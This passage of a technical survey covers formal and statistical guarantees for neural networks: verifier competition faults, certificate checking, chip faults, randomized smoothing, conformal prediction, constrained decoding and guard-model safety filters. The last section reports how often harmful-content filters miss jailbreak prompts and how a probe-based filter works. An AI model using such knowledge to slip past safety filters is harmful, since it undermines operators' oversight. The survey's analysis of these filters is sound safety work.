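| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | Logical formulas encoded as networks |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | 7 on distorted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
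| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 6 | 1 | Logical formulas encoded as networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Problems with hidden counterexamples |

These counts include both false proofs, which are the more dangerous fault, and real violations reported with an invalid counterexample, which mostly waste an engineer's time. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. That bug probably explains most of Agate's 955 faults, since none of its counterexamples were accepted. The totals for the other verifiers don't show which kind of fault occurred.

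A verifier can also give false proofs without losing points. When verifiers disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another entrant finds a counterexample. ACT returned "proved" for all 200 problems on vision transformers, while no other verifier proved more than 123. It lost no points, but that benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but the contest results are not enough to confirm it.

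SobolBox, a clearer case, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and returns "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, but 204 of them still counted as correct because a guess that a property holds is often right.

Benchmarks with planted answers are a better test. In the one built from logical formulas, half of the 100 problems have a counterexample and half do not. Another, SoundnessBench, has 60 problems, some with counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. Five verifiers each proved the property in 14 of them and no verifier proved more, so the other 46 probably all have counterexamples. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this benchmark, and their verifier's only faulty result was on it. The organisers are considering making the planted answers official, so that a false proof would lose points even if no entrant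 found the counterexample.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a "counterexample" to it. Now the input must satisfy the problem's rules exactly, and the organisers run the network on it using one fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property, the counterexample stands. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the result can't count against an entrant that returned "proved".

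Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also involves rounding, so close cases may give different results on another system. A company would also have to choose a system for its reference run, and it should use the exact software and chip that it plans to deploy.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, wrote the verifier Vibecheck for Wehbe and Bak. Vibecheck finished second and had no faulty results. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, which finished eleventh with 58 faulty results.

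A false proof from Vibecheck could be detected only on problems with a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 problems. By the 3/n rule, no false proofs in about 1,182 chances puts a 95% upper limit of roughly 1 in 400 on Vibecheck's rate of false proofs for such problems. This limit applies to a company's own problems only if they resemble the contest's. The result is good for two months of work, but far from enough to replace testing on an aircraft.

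To use Vibecheck that way, a company would need to qualify it under the stricter rules for verification tools. Qualification relies largely on evidence about how people specified, built and checked the tool, and a contest result can't replace that evidence. Engineers could produce this evidence for AI-written code, but they would have to write requirements for the tool, review its code against them and test it. They would have to repeat some of that work whenever the AI model rewrote part of the tool, which could use up much of the time the model had saved.

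Checking a result with a second verifier helps less if the two verifiers share methods or code. Vibecheck adjusts its limits on ReLU nodes in the style of α,β-CROWN, and SuperSimple uses a library from the α,β-CROWN team. An error in a shared method could lead several verifiers to the same wrong answer, just as separate teams of programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

### Proofs that a small program can check

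An easier option is to have the verifier produce evidence that can be checked for each result. A counterexample is already easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. For a verdict of "proved", the verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Engineers then need to trust only the checker. They already do something similar when they test a compiler's output instead of qualifying the compiler.

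Take the earlier three-case proof that the toy network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. For each case, the certificate lists known limits and a multiplier for each one:

| Case | Limit on y before the multipliers | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes on | y = 2x1 − 1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 1 |
| Only the second node on | y = x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 1 |
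| Second node off | y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 | ½ × (x1 ≤ 1), ½ × (−x2 ≤ 0) | y ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every possibility, that each starting formula follows from the network, and that no multiplier is negative. It then multiplies and adds. How the verifier found the multipliers doesn't matter, so the search can use rounded arithmetic, a graphics processor or code written by an AI model. If the checker calculates in exact fractions, poor multipliers can make a proof fail but can't make a false claim pass.

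Certificates and exact arithmetic take extra time and storage, which grow with the number of cases. On one ACAS Xu problem, an earlier version of CORA's method needed up to 133,438 cases. If a certificate had one multiplier for each of the network's 300 nodes in every case, it would contain about 40 million numbers. The verifier would have to record all of them, and exact fractions are slower to process than rounded numbers. This is practical for a proof that a company produces once before deployment, but less so for checks that must run while a car is moving.

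The checker can have bugs too. Marabou, a verifier that can produce certificates, at first had a checker that had not been proved correct. Researchers have since built a checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them.

Murray divided the labour in the same way, using AI models to develop much of the theory and the Rocq proofs and then auditing the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements. Rocq checked that the proofs followed, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. For instance, checking a certificate for a real-number network removes the need to trust the verifier, but it does not narrow the gap between that network and its implementation.

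### Faults in the chip

A proof about a program also assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a worn or badly made circuit can multiply numbers incorrectly, sometimes only at certain temperatures or for certain numbers. Some faults are detected because the chip reports an error or the program crashes. When the calculation continues with a wrong number and no warning, engineers call it silent data corruption.

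The effect depends on which bit is wrong. Suppose a network has a weight of 0.5 in the 32-bit format. Flipping the last bit changes it by 0.00000006, less than the rounding error in many nodes. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10^38.

To compare such faults with the limits in safety standards, engineers need to count silent faults separately and calculate rates per device-hour. In an invented example, 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million device-hours. In that time, 200 faults stop the program, and engineers later discover two silent ones. The detected rate is 2 × 10^-5 per device-hour and the silent rate is 2 × 10^-7.

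Silent faults are rarer than detected ones but may be more dangerous. A machine that can stop safely may survive a detected fault, but it cannot respond to an undetected one. If every silent fault led to a catastrophe, a rate of 2 × 10^-7 per hour would be 200 times the airliner limit of 10^-9 per hour. Spreading a model over eight chips would multiply the rate by eight.

The true rate of dangerous outputs could be much lower than calculated, because many corrupted numbers don't change the final answer. It could also be higher, because the count includes only silent faults that someone eventually found. A low average across a data centre can also hide a single defective chip that fails repeatedly while the others work perfectly, so it doesn't show that the chip in a particular car is reliable.

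Safety engineers have long had methods for catching faults like these. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of bits, typically enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. It protects numbers in storage but not the circuits that multiply them. Lockstep processors check those circuits by running the same instructions on two cores and comparing the results. Car makers use such methods to meet the hardware requirements of the stricter ASIL grades.

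Lockstep works only if two healthy processors produce identical results. Two graphics processors that add numbers in different orders would constantly produce different results even when neither was faulty, so fixing the order of addition helps with detecting hardware faults as well as with verification. Lockstep also roughly doubles the hardware, a serious expense for a large model. It can't detect a mistake in the network, because both processors use the same weights.

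A checksum takes much less computation. Suppose a layer has two nodes with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the inputs are 5 and 6. The nodes give 17 and 39, which total 56. The chip can also compute that total by first adding the weights for each input: (1 + 3) × 5 + (2 + 4) × 6 = 56. If a faulty circuit gives 49 instead of 39, the two totals no longer match. In a layer of 1,000 nodes, the check adds about as much work as one more node.

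In floating point the two totals will rarely match exactly, so the check needs a tolerance to avoid constant false alarms. If the tolerance is set at the limit on rounding error, no healthy chip will exceed it. Some small corruptions will pass the check, but a proof can still hold despite them if its error allowance covers both that tolerance and ordinary rounding.

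## What do certificates based on random sampling guarantee?

A verifier that carries bounds through every layer takes too long on a large network. Sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. The tester runs the network many times, counts the results and derives a guarantee from the counts. An unlucky sample can make the guarantee wrong, but the tester sets a limit on that risk in advance.

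Researchers mainly use two certification methods based on random sampling. Randomized smoothing certifies that small changes to an input do not change a classifier's answer. Conformal prediction gives sets of answers that contain the right one with a stated probability.

### Voting under noise

Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a new one built around it. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to every colour value, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the class the network chose most often. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

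Suppose the original network gives the winning class for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then gives the same class for every photo closer than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99 give R ≈ 1.16. The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value.

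The theorem works because changing the photo also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. For a given p_A, the winning class loses the most votes when the network separates it from the other classes by a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. In this worst case, a change of length d leaves the winning class with a Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) share of the vote. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% and a change of length 1 leaves at least 63%. The share can't fall to 50%, where another class could win, until the change reaches length 1.16.

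Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the network picks that class. If the network picks it for 99,100 of them, a standard formula puts p_A at 0.99 or more, with a risk of at most α = 0.001 that the true value is lower.

Unlike the 3/n limit from ordinary testing, this certificate holds against an attacker. The tester generates the noise and so knows its distribution exactly, and the theorem turns the counts into a statement about every change shorter than R, including one that an attacker designs. RoMA covers only random disturbances, and it relies on the network's scores fitting a normal curve, whereas smoothing needs only the counts. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit one, for instance when random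 typing errors disturb a language model's input.

### Why an α of 10^-9 is not a failure rate

Lowering α takes relatively few extra copies. If all n copies get the same class, the tester can conclude that p_A is at least α^(1/n). Establishing that p_A is at least 0.99 then takes 688 copies at α = 10^-3 and 2,062 at α = 10^-9. The number only triples because it is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α. Certifying a larger radius takes many more copies. At α = 10^-3, 200 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.83σ, and 100,000 copies can certify at most 3.81σ.

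In these certificates, α is the chance that unlucky noise leads the tester to certify too large a radius for one photo. It doesn't measure how often the classifier makes mistakes, so an α of 10^-9 is not equivalent to the aviation limit of 10^-9 per hour. A tester could certify a wrong label as stable even at α = 10^-9. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports on a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, that gave the wrong label, or none, for 21 of 100 unaltered photos.

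Each certificate also covers only one photo and one kind of change. An ImageNet photo usually enters the network as 150,528 colour values. Nobody would notice if all of them were brightened by one step out of 255, but that is a change of length 1.52, which is outside the radius of 1.16. Turning the camera slightly can change the values by far more. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotations, shifts and changes to discrete values, but a certificate for rotation does not cover fog. Attackers can also choose changes that no certificate covers, so a model with certified robustness is not necessarily secure (*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, 2025).

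### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary network does badly on very noisy photos, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They used a diffusion model to remove noise from each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Together the two networks have 857 million parameters, about six times as many as VGG16.

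Two 2025 papers developed this idea. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify. Hedayatnia and colleagues kept the separate denoiser and trained the classifier on cases where the denoiser's estimate of the noise was far off. The last three columns of the table give certified accuracy at each distance.

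| Approach | Test photos | Copies per photo | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Ready-made denoiser, 2022 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Single network, 2025 | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Training on denoiser errors, 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The progress since 2022 is smaller than it looks. A result of 74% on 100 photos has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the gain at 0.5 could be chance. Results also depend on the classifier. When Lei and colleagues repeated the 2022 method with a smaller classifier, it reached 61% at 0.5 instead of the original 71%.

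More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys detail in the photo. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet photos correctly. With smoothing, the best accuracy on unaltered photos was 70% at noise level σ = 1 and 48% at σ = 2. They conclude that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks. Some classes may also lose more accuracy than others, since smoothing can shrink their regions more.

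Certification is slow because it requires so many copies. On one graphics processor, Lei and colleagues needed 6 seconds per photo with 10,000 copies, while the slowest method they compared took 52 minutes. A company can accept such delays when certifying a test set, but a car can't certify each camera image this way while driving.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method runs the network once, uses a formula to approximate how noise would affect its scores, and draws samples from that approximation. The confidence limit covers chance error in the samples but not error in the formula. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that their certificates are valid. However, the formula treats most of the network as linear near the photo, which suits small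 noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on an ImageNet photo has a length of about 194. Without a proved limit on the approximation error, these certificates are weaker evidence than ones from sampling the real network.

Ordinary smoothing errs safely, by understating robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model that detects hostile traffic on computer networks, adding noise to the features that describe the traffic. The share of cases that withstood actual attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified share. Part of this gap probably comes from using only 200 noisy copies. Another part may arise because the researchers designed the attacks against a different model and then transferred them.

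### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction concerns ordinary inputs, not attacks. The tester first collects n labelled photos that the network did not see in training, known as the calibration set. Each photo gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score marks a photo that the network handled badly. The tester sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as a threshold, where

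k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new photo, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration photos and an α of 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.85, the system outputs every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a photo that the network rates 60% cat, 30% dog and 4% fox, the output is "cat or dog".

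The guarantee comes from ranking the new photo's score for its true label among the 99 others. If every order of the 100 photos is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of at least 95%, and in that case the output contains the true label. This requires no assumptions about the network, though a poor network gives larger sets.

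The same argument gives the amount of data a small α requires. With n calibration photos, k is at most n only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). An α of 10^-9 therefore needs at least 999,999,999 labelled photos. With fewer, no threshold exists and the system has to output every label, which always includes the correct one but doesn't help identify it.

Even a billion photos would give the desired error rate only on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. When the threshold is the highest score in one particular set of n photos, the chance that the true error rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to n trials without a failure in ordinary testing, so 95% confidence in a rate below 10^-9 again takes 3 billion cases.

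### Averages and exchangeability

Exchangeability is the assumption that every order is equally likely. It holds if the calibration photos and the new photo are independent draws from the same source. It fails if the calibration photos come from summer and the new one from winter, or if an attacker picks the new one. Less obviously, it also fails if the calibration photos are all frames from a single drive. A thousand frames of one street resemble each other much more than they resemble a frame from tomorrow's journey, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent photos.

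Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all inputs. A car might take 90% of its photos by day and 10% at night. If its prediction sets contain the right label 99% of the time by day and 59% at night, the overall figure is 95%, as promised. But that average gives little protection to a pedestrian at night, when the sets miss the right label 41% of the time.

A tester can calibrate day and night separately, but each group then needs its own calibration set. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a finite sample generally can't guarantee exact coverage for each kind of case, so researchers aim for compromises between coverage on average and coverage for each individual case.

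### Sets, filters and language models

A language model answering multiple-choice questions is a classifier, so the method applies directly. Customers can use some versions of the method on a commercial model because those versions do not need the model's internal probabilities.

Open questions are harder because nobody can list all possible answers, so the system has to build its set from answers the model generates. If the model never produces a correct answer to 15% of the questions, sets made from its answers cannot reach 90% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses this limit. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) is another attempt to extend conformal methods to generated text.

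Another approach removes doubtful claims from an answer. The system splits the answer into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every calibration answer, someone checks the claims and records the highest score among the false ones. The threshold is a high quantile of these scores. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold, and the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies conformal methods to the opening part of a model's written reasoning.

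The guarantee depends on how accurately the calibration claims are checked. If a second language model labels them as true or false, the guarantee applies to that model's labels rather than to actual truth. If people check them, the time required limits how small α can be. At half an hour per answer, an α of 0.01 takes about 50 hours of checking, and an α of 10^-4 takes about 5,000.

Filtering can also remove too much. If the model is confidently wrong in one answer in ten, a system with α = 0.05 must set its threshold high enough to catch at least half of those errors, which also deletes many true claims. Even deleting everything satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores to each prompt, which should allow lighter filtering on easy topics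 and heavier filtering on hard ones. Coverage becomes more even in practice, but the formal guarantee is still an average over prompts.

### Systems that move

Reachability analysis finds which states a system can reach from given starting points, and conformal prediction offers a version based on sampling. A tester could simulate 999 drone encounters, record the drone's largest deviation from a predicted path in each, and use the largest of these as the width of a tube around the prediction. The drone then has at least a 99.9% probability of staying inside the tube throughout a new encounter from the same simulator. This guarantee holds even if errors cluster within an encounter, because each encounter counts as one case.

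Simulating a billion encounters at a thousand a second would take less than 12 days, so even an α of 10^-9 is feasible. But the result applies only to the distribution of encounters that the simulator generates. For example, a tube based on the 150 million simulations of the ACAS Xu adviser could have missed the high-speed near collision that Bak and Tran found by systematic search.

### Shift, large sets and abstention

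The usual objection to conformal guarantees is that conditions change after calibration, and this matters far more when the target error rate is very low. If no event becomes more or less likely by more than two percentage points, 90% coverage can't fall below 88%, so defenders can fairly say that a guarantee at that level weakens gradually. But if the target is one error in a billion, the same shift could raise the error rate to 2%, which is 20 million times the target.

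Engineers can recalibrate on recent cases or give more weight to old cases that resemble current ones. Both require some knowledge of what has changed, and recalibration also requires fresh labels. If a system's errors are rare but fatal, engineers can't wait for enough of them to correct its threshold.

Large sets are a less serious objection. A set of 200 possible labels is no use to someone who wants to identify a bird, but a car does not need a single label, because it can brake whenever "pedestrian" is in the set. Larger sets cause more unnecessary braking, which engineers can measure and reduce with a better network.

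A smoothed classifier abstains when its vote is too close. On ImageNet, one of the 2019 classifiers abstained on 12% of photos when it voted over 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. But an attacker can exploit this by making a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. The classifier then often abstains, though it rarely gives a wrong answer.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) combine abstention with statistical guarantees. A guarantee that limits wrong answers as a share of all questions can still allow a high error rate among the answers given. If a model answers only 10% of questions and the limit is 5% of all questions, half of its answers could be wrong. A user would want a limit on the error rate among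 the answers given, which is harder to achieve because the model may answer few questions.

Abstaining is safe only if the system has a safe fallback. A chatbot can refer a medical question to a doctor, but a car that abstains from classifying an object ahead still has to brake, steer or carry on. If the car has no safe fallback, engineers should count its abstentions as failures.

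## What can be guaranteed about a language model's output?

Verifiers cannot yet handle the language models that companies deploy, but engineers can put rules into the ordinary code that picks each token, and those rules hold whatever the network computes. Constrained decoding, as this is called, gives firm guarantees about the form of a text but hardly any about its meaning. To catch harmful content, companies use filters that are themselves trained networks, and they can measure how often a filter fails but can't prove that it won't fail.

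### Blocking invalid tokens

Suppose a language model controls a thermostat, and its output must be "heat" or "cool" followed by a whole number from 15 to 25. An engineer writes this rule as a grammar, and a program turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. In the first state, the model can only write "heat" or "cool". After "heat 1" it can only add a digit from 5 to 9, and after "heat 2" a digit from 0 to 5. Once the number is complete, it can only produce the token that ends the output.

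At each step the engine sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Engineers call this masking. Suppose that after "heat 1" the model gives the forbidden token "4" a probability of 0.5, the allowed tokens "5" and "8" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and other forbidden tokens the remaining 0.1. Masking leaves "5" with 0.75 and "8" with 0.25.

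JSON, a format many programs use to exchange data, allows brackets within brackets to any depth, so the automaton also needs a stack to record which brackets are still open. Tokens complicate the check because one token may contain a closing quotation mark, a comma and the start of the next word. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact test, under which a token is valid if the output so far, plus that token, could be extended into text the grammar accepts. The end token is valid only if the output is already complete.

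*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves by induction that every output that reaches the end token fits the grammar. The empty output can still become a valid one, every permitted token keeps that true, and generation can end only on a complete output. The proof assumes nothing about the network's weights, so it holds for models far larger than GPT-2 and for every possible random draw. Rounding can't break the guarantee either, because a blocked token has a probability of exactly zero.

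### Unfinished output, unsupported rules and bugs

The proof does not show that an output will ever reach the end token, a limit that *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also states for its own method. Services cap the length of an answer, and a model that hits the cap halfway through a JSON object leaves brackets open. To prevent this, the decoder in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) always keeps one complete ending that fits the remaining length, and departs from it only for a token that has a verified ending of its own. If an ending exists at the start, the output is guaranteed to finish in valid form. This could hide missing content, though. If the decoder closes a list of drug interactions early for lack of space, the list looks finished, without the open bracket that would have shown it was cut off.

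Engines also don't support every rule that users write. A JSON schema lists the fields an output must have and what each may contain, and the schema language has dozens of features. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 10,000 schemas from real projects and tested six engines on most of them. The table shows how many schemas each engine accepted and how often it then produced a valid output. It covers fairly simple schemas for function calls and a harder set from GitHub.

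| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Valid if accepted | Hard GitHub set: accepted | Valid if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

A failure here does not always mean a broken guarantee. Geng and colleagues stopped any generation after 40 seconds, and most of Outlines' failures were timeouts. OpenAI's results also came from a different model. OpenAI's engine accepted few of the hard schemas but kept to every one it accepted. It accepted at most about 110, so by the 3/n rule its perfect record rules out only failure rates above about 3%. The benchmark comes from the project behind Guidance, the open engine that did best on it.

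Bugs show up more clearly in the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of tests with known answers. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. An engine that skips a rule such as "at most 25" would let the thermostat receive "heat 30". XGrammar also blocked valid outputs in five categories, and Guidance did so in seven. Blocking valid outputs is the safer fault, although it can force a model away from the right answer.

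More recent tests suggest that coverage is still a problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of JSON Schema, and that none produced any valid output for a 369-field schema for company financial reports. On easier tasks the method works as intended. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that, for every model tested, a grammar built from the specific schema did better than a general JSON grammar, and both did better than unconstrained decoding.

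A company can protect itself against most of these faults by running an ordinary validator on the finished text and rejecting whatever fails. Then the guarantee that no invalid output gets through depends on the validator, which is a much simpler program than the engine. Masking still helps because it makes rejections rarer.

### Code that compiles

Programming languages have rules that an ordinary grammar can't express, for example that a function expecting text must not receive a number. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from language models broke such typing rules, while 6% were syntax errors. Their engine therefore tracks the type of every variable and permits a token only if it can find a way to complete the expression with the right type. If "num" is a number and the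 function needs text, the engine blocks a closing bracket after "num" but permits ".toString()", which converts the number to text.

Checking every token in the vocabulary this way took longer than the five-minute limit on every test program. The engine instead checks only the token the model draws, and has the model draw again if that token is invalid. With the smallest model, the first draw was valid 99.4% of the time.

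Across six open models, the number of newly written or translated programs that failed to compile fell by 75% on one set of problems and 52% on another. The median time to write a program rose by 39% and 52%, respectively. Some errors remained because the engine covers only part of TypeScript and because the models never finished some programs. In one, the engine blocked a call to a function that did not exist, and the model then kept adding text conversions without ending the line. The engine has over 11,000 lines of Python code, which Mündler and colleagues tested but did not prove correct.

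Reducing compilation errors made only slightly more programs correct. In one test of the strongest model, Qwen2.5 32B, the constraint cut the number of programs that failed to compile from 17 of 636 to two, but raised the share that passed their tests only from 79.6% to 81.8%. Nearly a fifth of the programs were still wrong, and almost all of those compiled. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones probably make fewer type errors for the constraint to prevent. The method in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) also enforces rules that depend on context. But an engine can enforce only rules that somebody has written down, and most programs have no complete written specification.

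### Valid form, wrong content

A grammar for thermostat commands can exclude a temperature of 30, which is visible in the text, but it can't exclude "cool 15" only when the house is freezing, because the text doesn't show whether the house needs heating. Similarly, a field that accepts any sentence will accept a false or dangerous one. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of the values separately from compliance with the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that errors of meaning remain after structural errors are eliminated, and that their extent depends on the size of the model.

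Narrowing the grammar gives a stronger guarantee. If the grammar allows only 200 sentences, all approved by a doctor, no unapproved sentence can reach a patient. The model could still pick the wrong sentence for a particular patient, and it can't answer questions that the 200 sentences don't cover.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking also changes which valid outputs the model tends to produce. Suppose the model starts an answer with A with a probability of 0.9 and with B with a probability of 0.1. Of the ways it would continue after A, only 1% are valid by probability, while everything it would write after B is valid. If we ran the model freely and kept only the valid outputs, A would account for

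0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08

of them. Masking permits both A and B at the first step, because each has at least one valid continuation, and so A keeps its probability of 0.9. The decoder then has to force the text after A into forms that the model considered very unlikely.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar says that a string starting with 0 may contain only 0s. There are 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with 0s, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

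Despite this distortion, the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form, but error rates measured without the grammar no longer apply. A model that is right 99% of the time without the grammar may do worse or better with it, so engineers have to test the model with the grammar enforced.

Researchers disagree about how much harm masking does in practice. Geng and colleagues found that it slightly improved accuracy on three reasoning tasks. On school arithmetic, the score rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* cites work from 2024 in which strict formats made reasoning worse. The format may explain part of the difference, since Geng and colleagues gave the model a free-text field for its reasoning before the answer field.

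Exact correction requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model will then produce a valid output, and nobody can compute that chance for a large model. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid outputs also gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes about nine attempts per valid output in the A and B example, and about a million if only one output in a million is valid.

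Other methods accept less precision or change the task. The exact target, as *AdapTrack* (2025) defines it, is that any two valid outputs should keep the ratio of probabilities they had without the constraint. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) only approximates this target, and *The Parser Already Knows* aims for a correction that takes little computation, using information the grammar engine already has. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first and applying the grammar only to a second version. With the draft in its context, the model gives valid tokens a higher probability, so the mask changes the distribution less. Writing the draft takes extra time, and the result still isn't the exact distribution.

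### Filters that judge meaning

A grammar can't recognise instructions for making a weapon, so companies train classifiers to do it. Such a classifier, called a guard model, reads a user's prompt, the main model's answer or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator blocks any text that scores above some threshold. A lower threshold means fewer misses (harmful texts that get through) but more false alarms (harmless texts that are blocked).

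In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers, and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a newer guard model, LR-GUARD. The table gives results for the guard models that best balanced the two kinds of error on TRACE, and for LR-GUARD on another test set.

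| Guard model | Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | TRACE, prompts | 9.58% | 9.11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | TRACE, reasoning | 13.65% | 15.77% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | TRACE, final answers | 10.60% | 14.76% |
| LR-GUARD | WildJailbreak | 3.30% | 9.05% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show that LR-GUARD is three times as good as the others. LR-GUARD's own false-alarm rate drops to 4.00% on a third test set. For TRACE, three language models voted on whether each text was harmful, and people stepped in where the models could not point to evidence, so the rates partly measure agreement with other models.

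False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because nearly half of the answers in TRACE are harmful, whereas very few answers in real use are. If 1,000 out of a million answers were harmful, a filter with the rates in the third row would miss 106 of them and block about 147,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the answers it blocked would be harmless.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reduced false alarms much further on a narrower task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model, which takes almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged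 0.05% of queries.

The 0.05% average covers all traffic, mostly from people who never mention chemistry, so it doesn't show how often the current system wrongly flags expert chemistry questions. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions in a general chemistry test and 26.05% in an expert-level one. Larger classifiers did better on expert questions.

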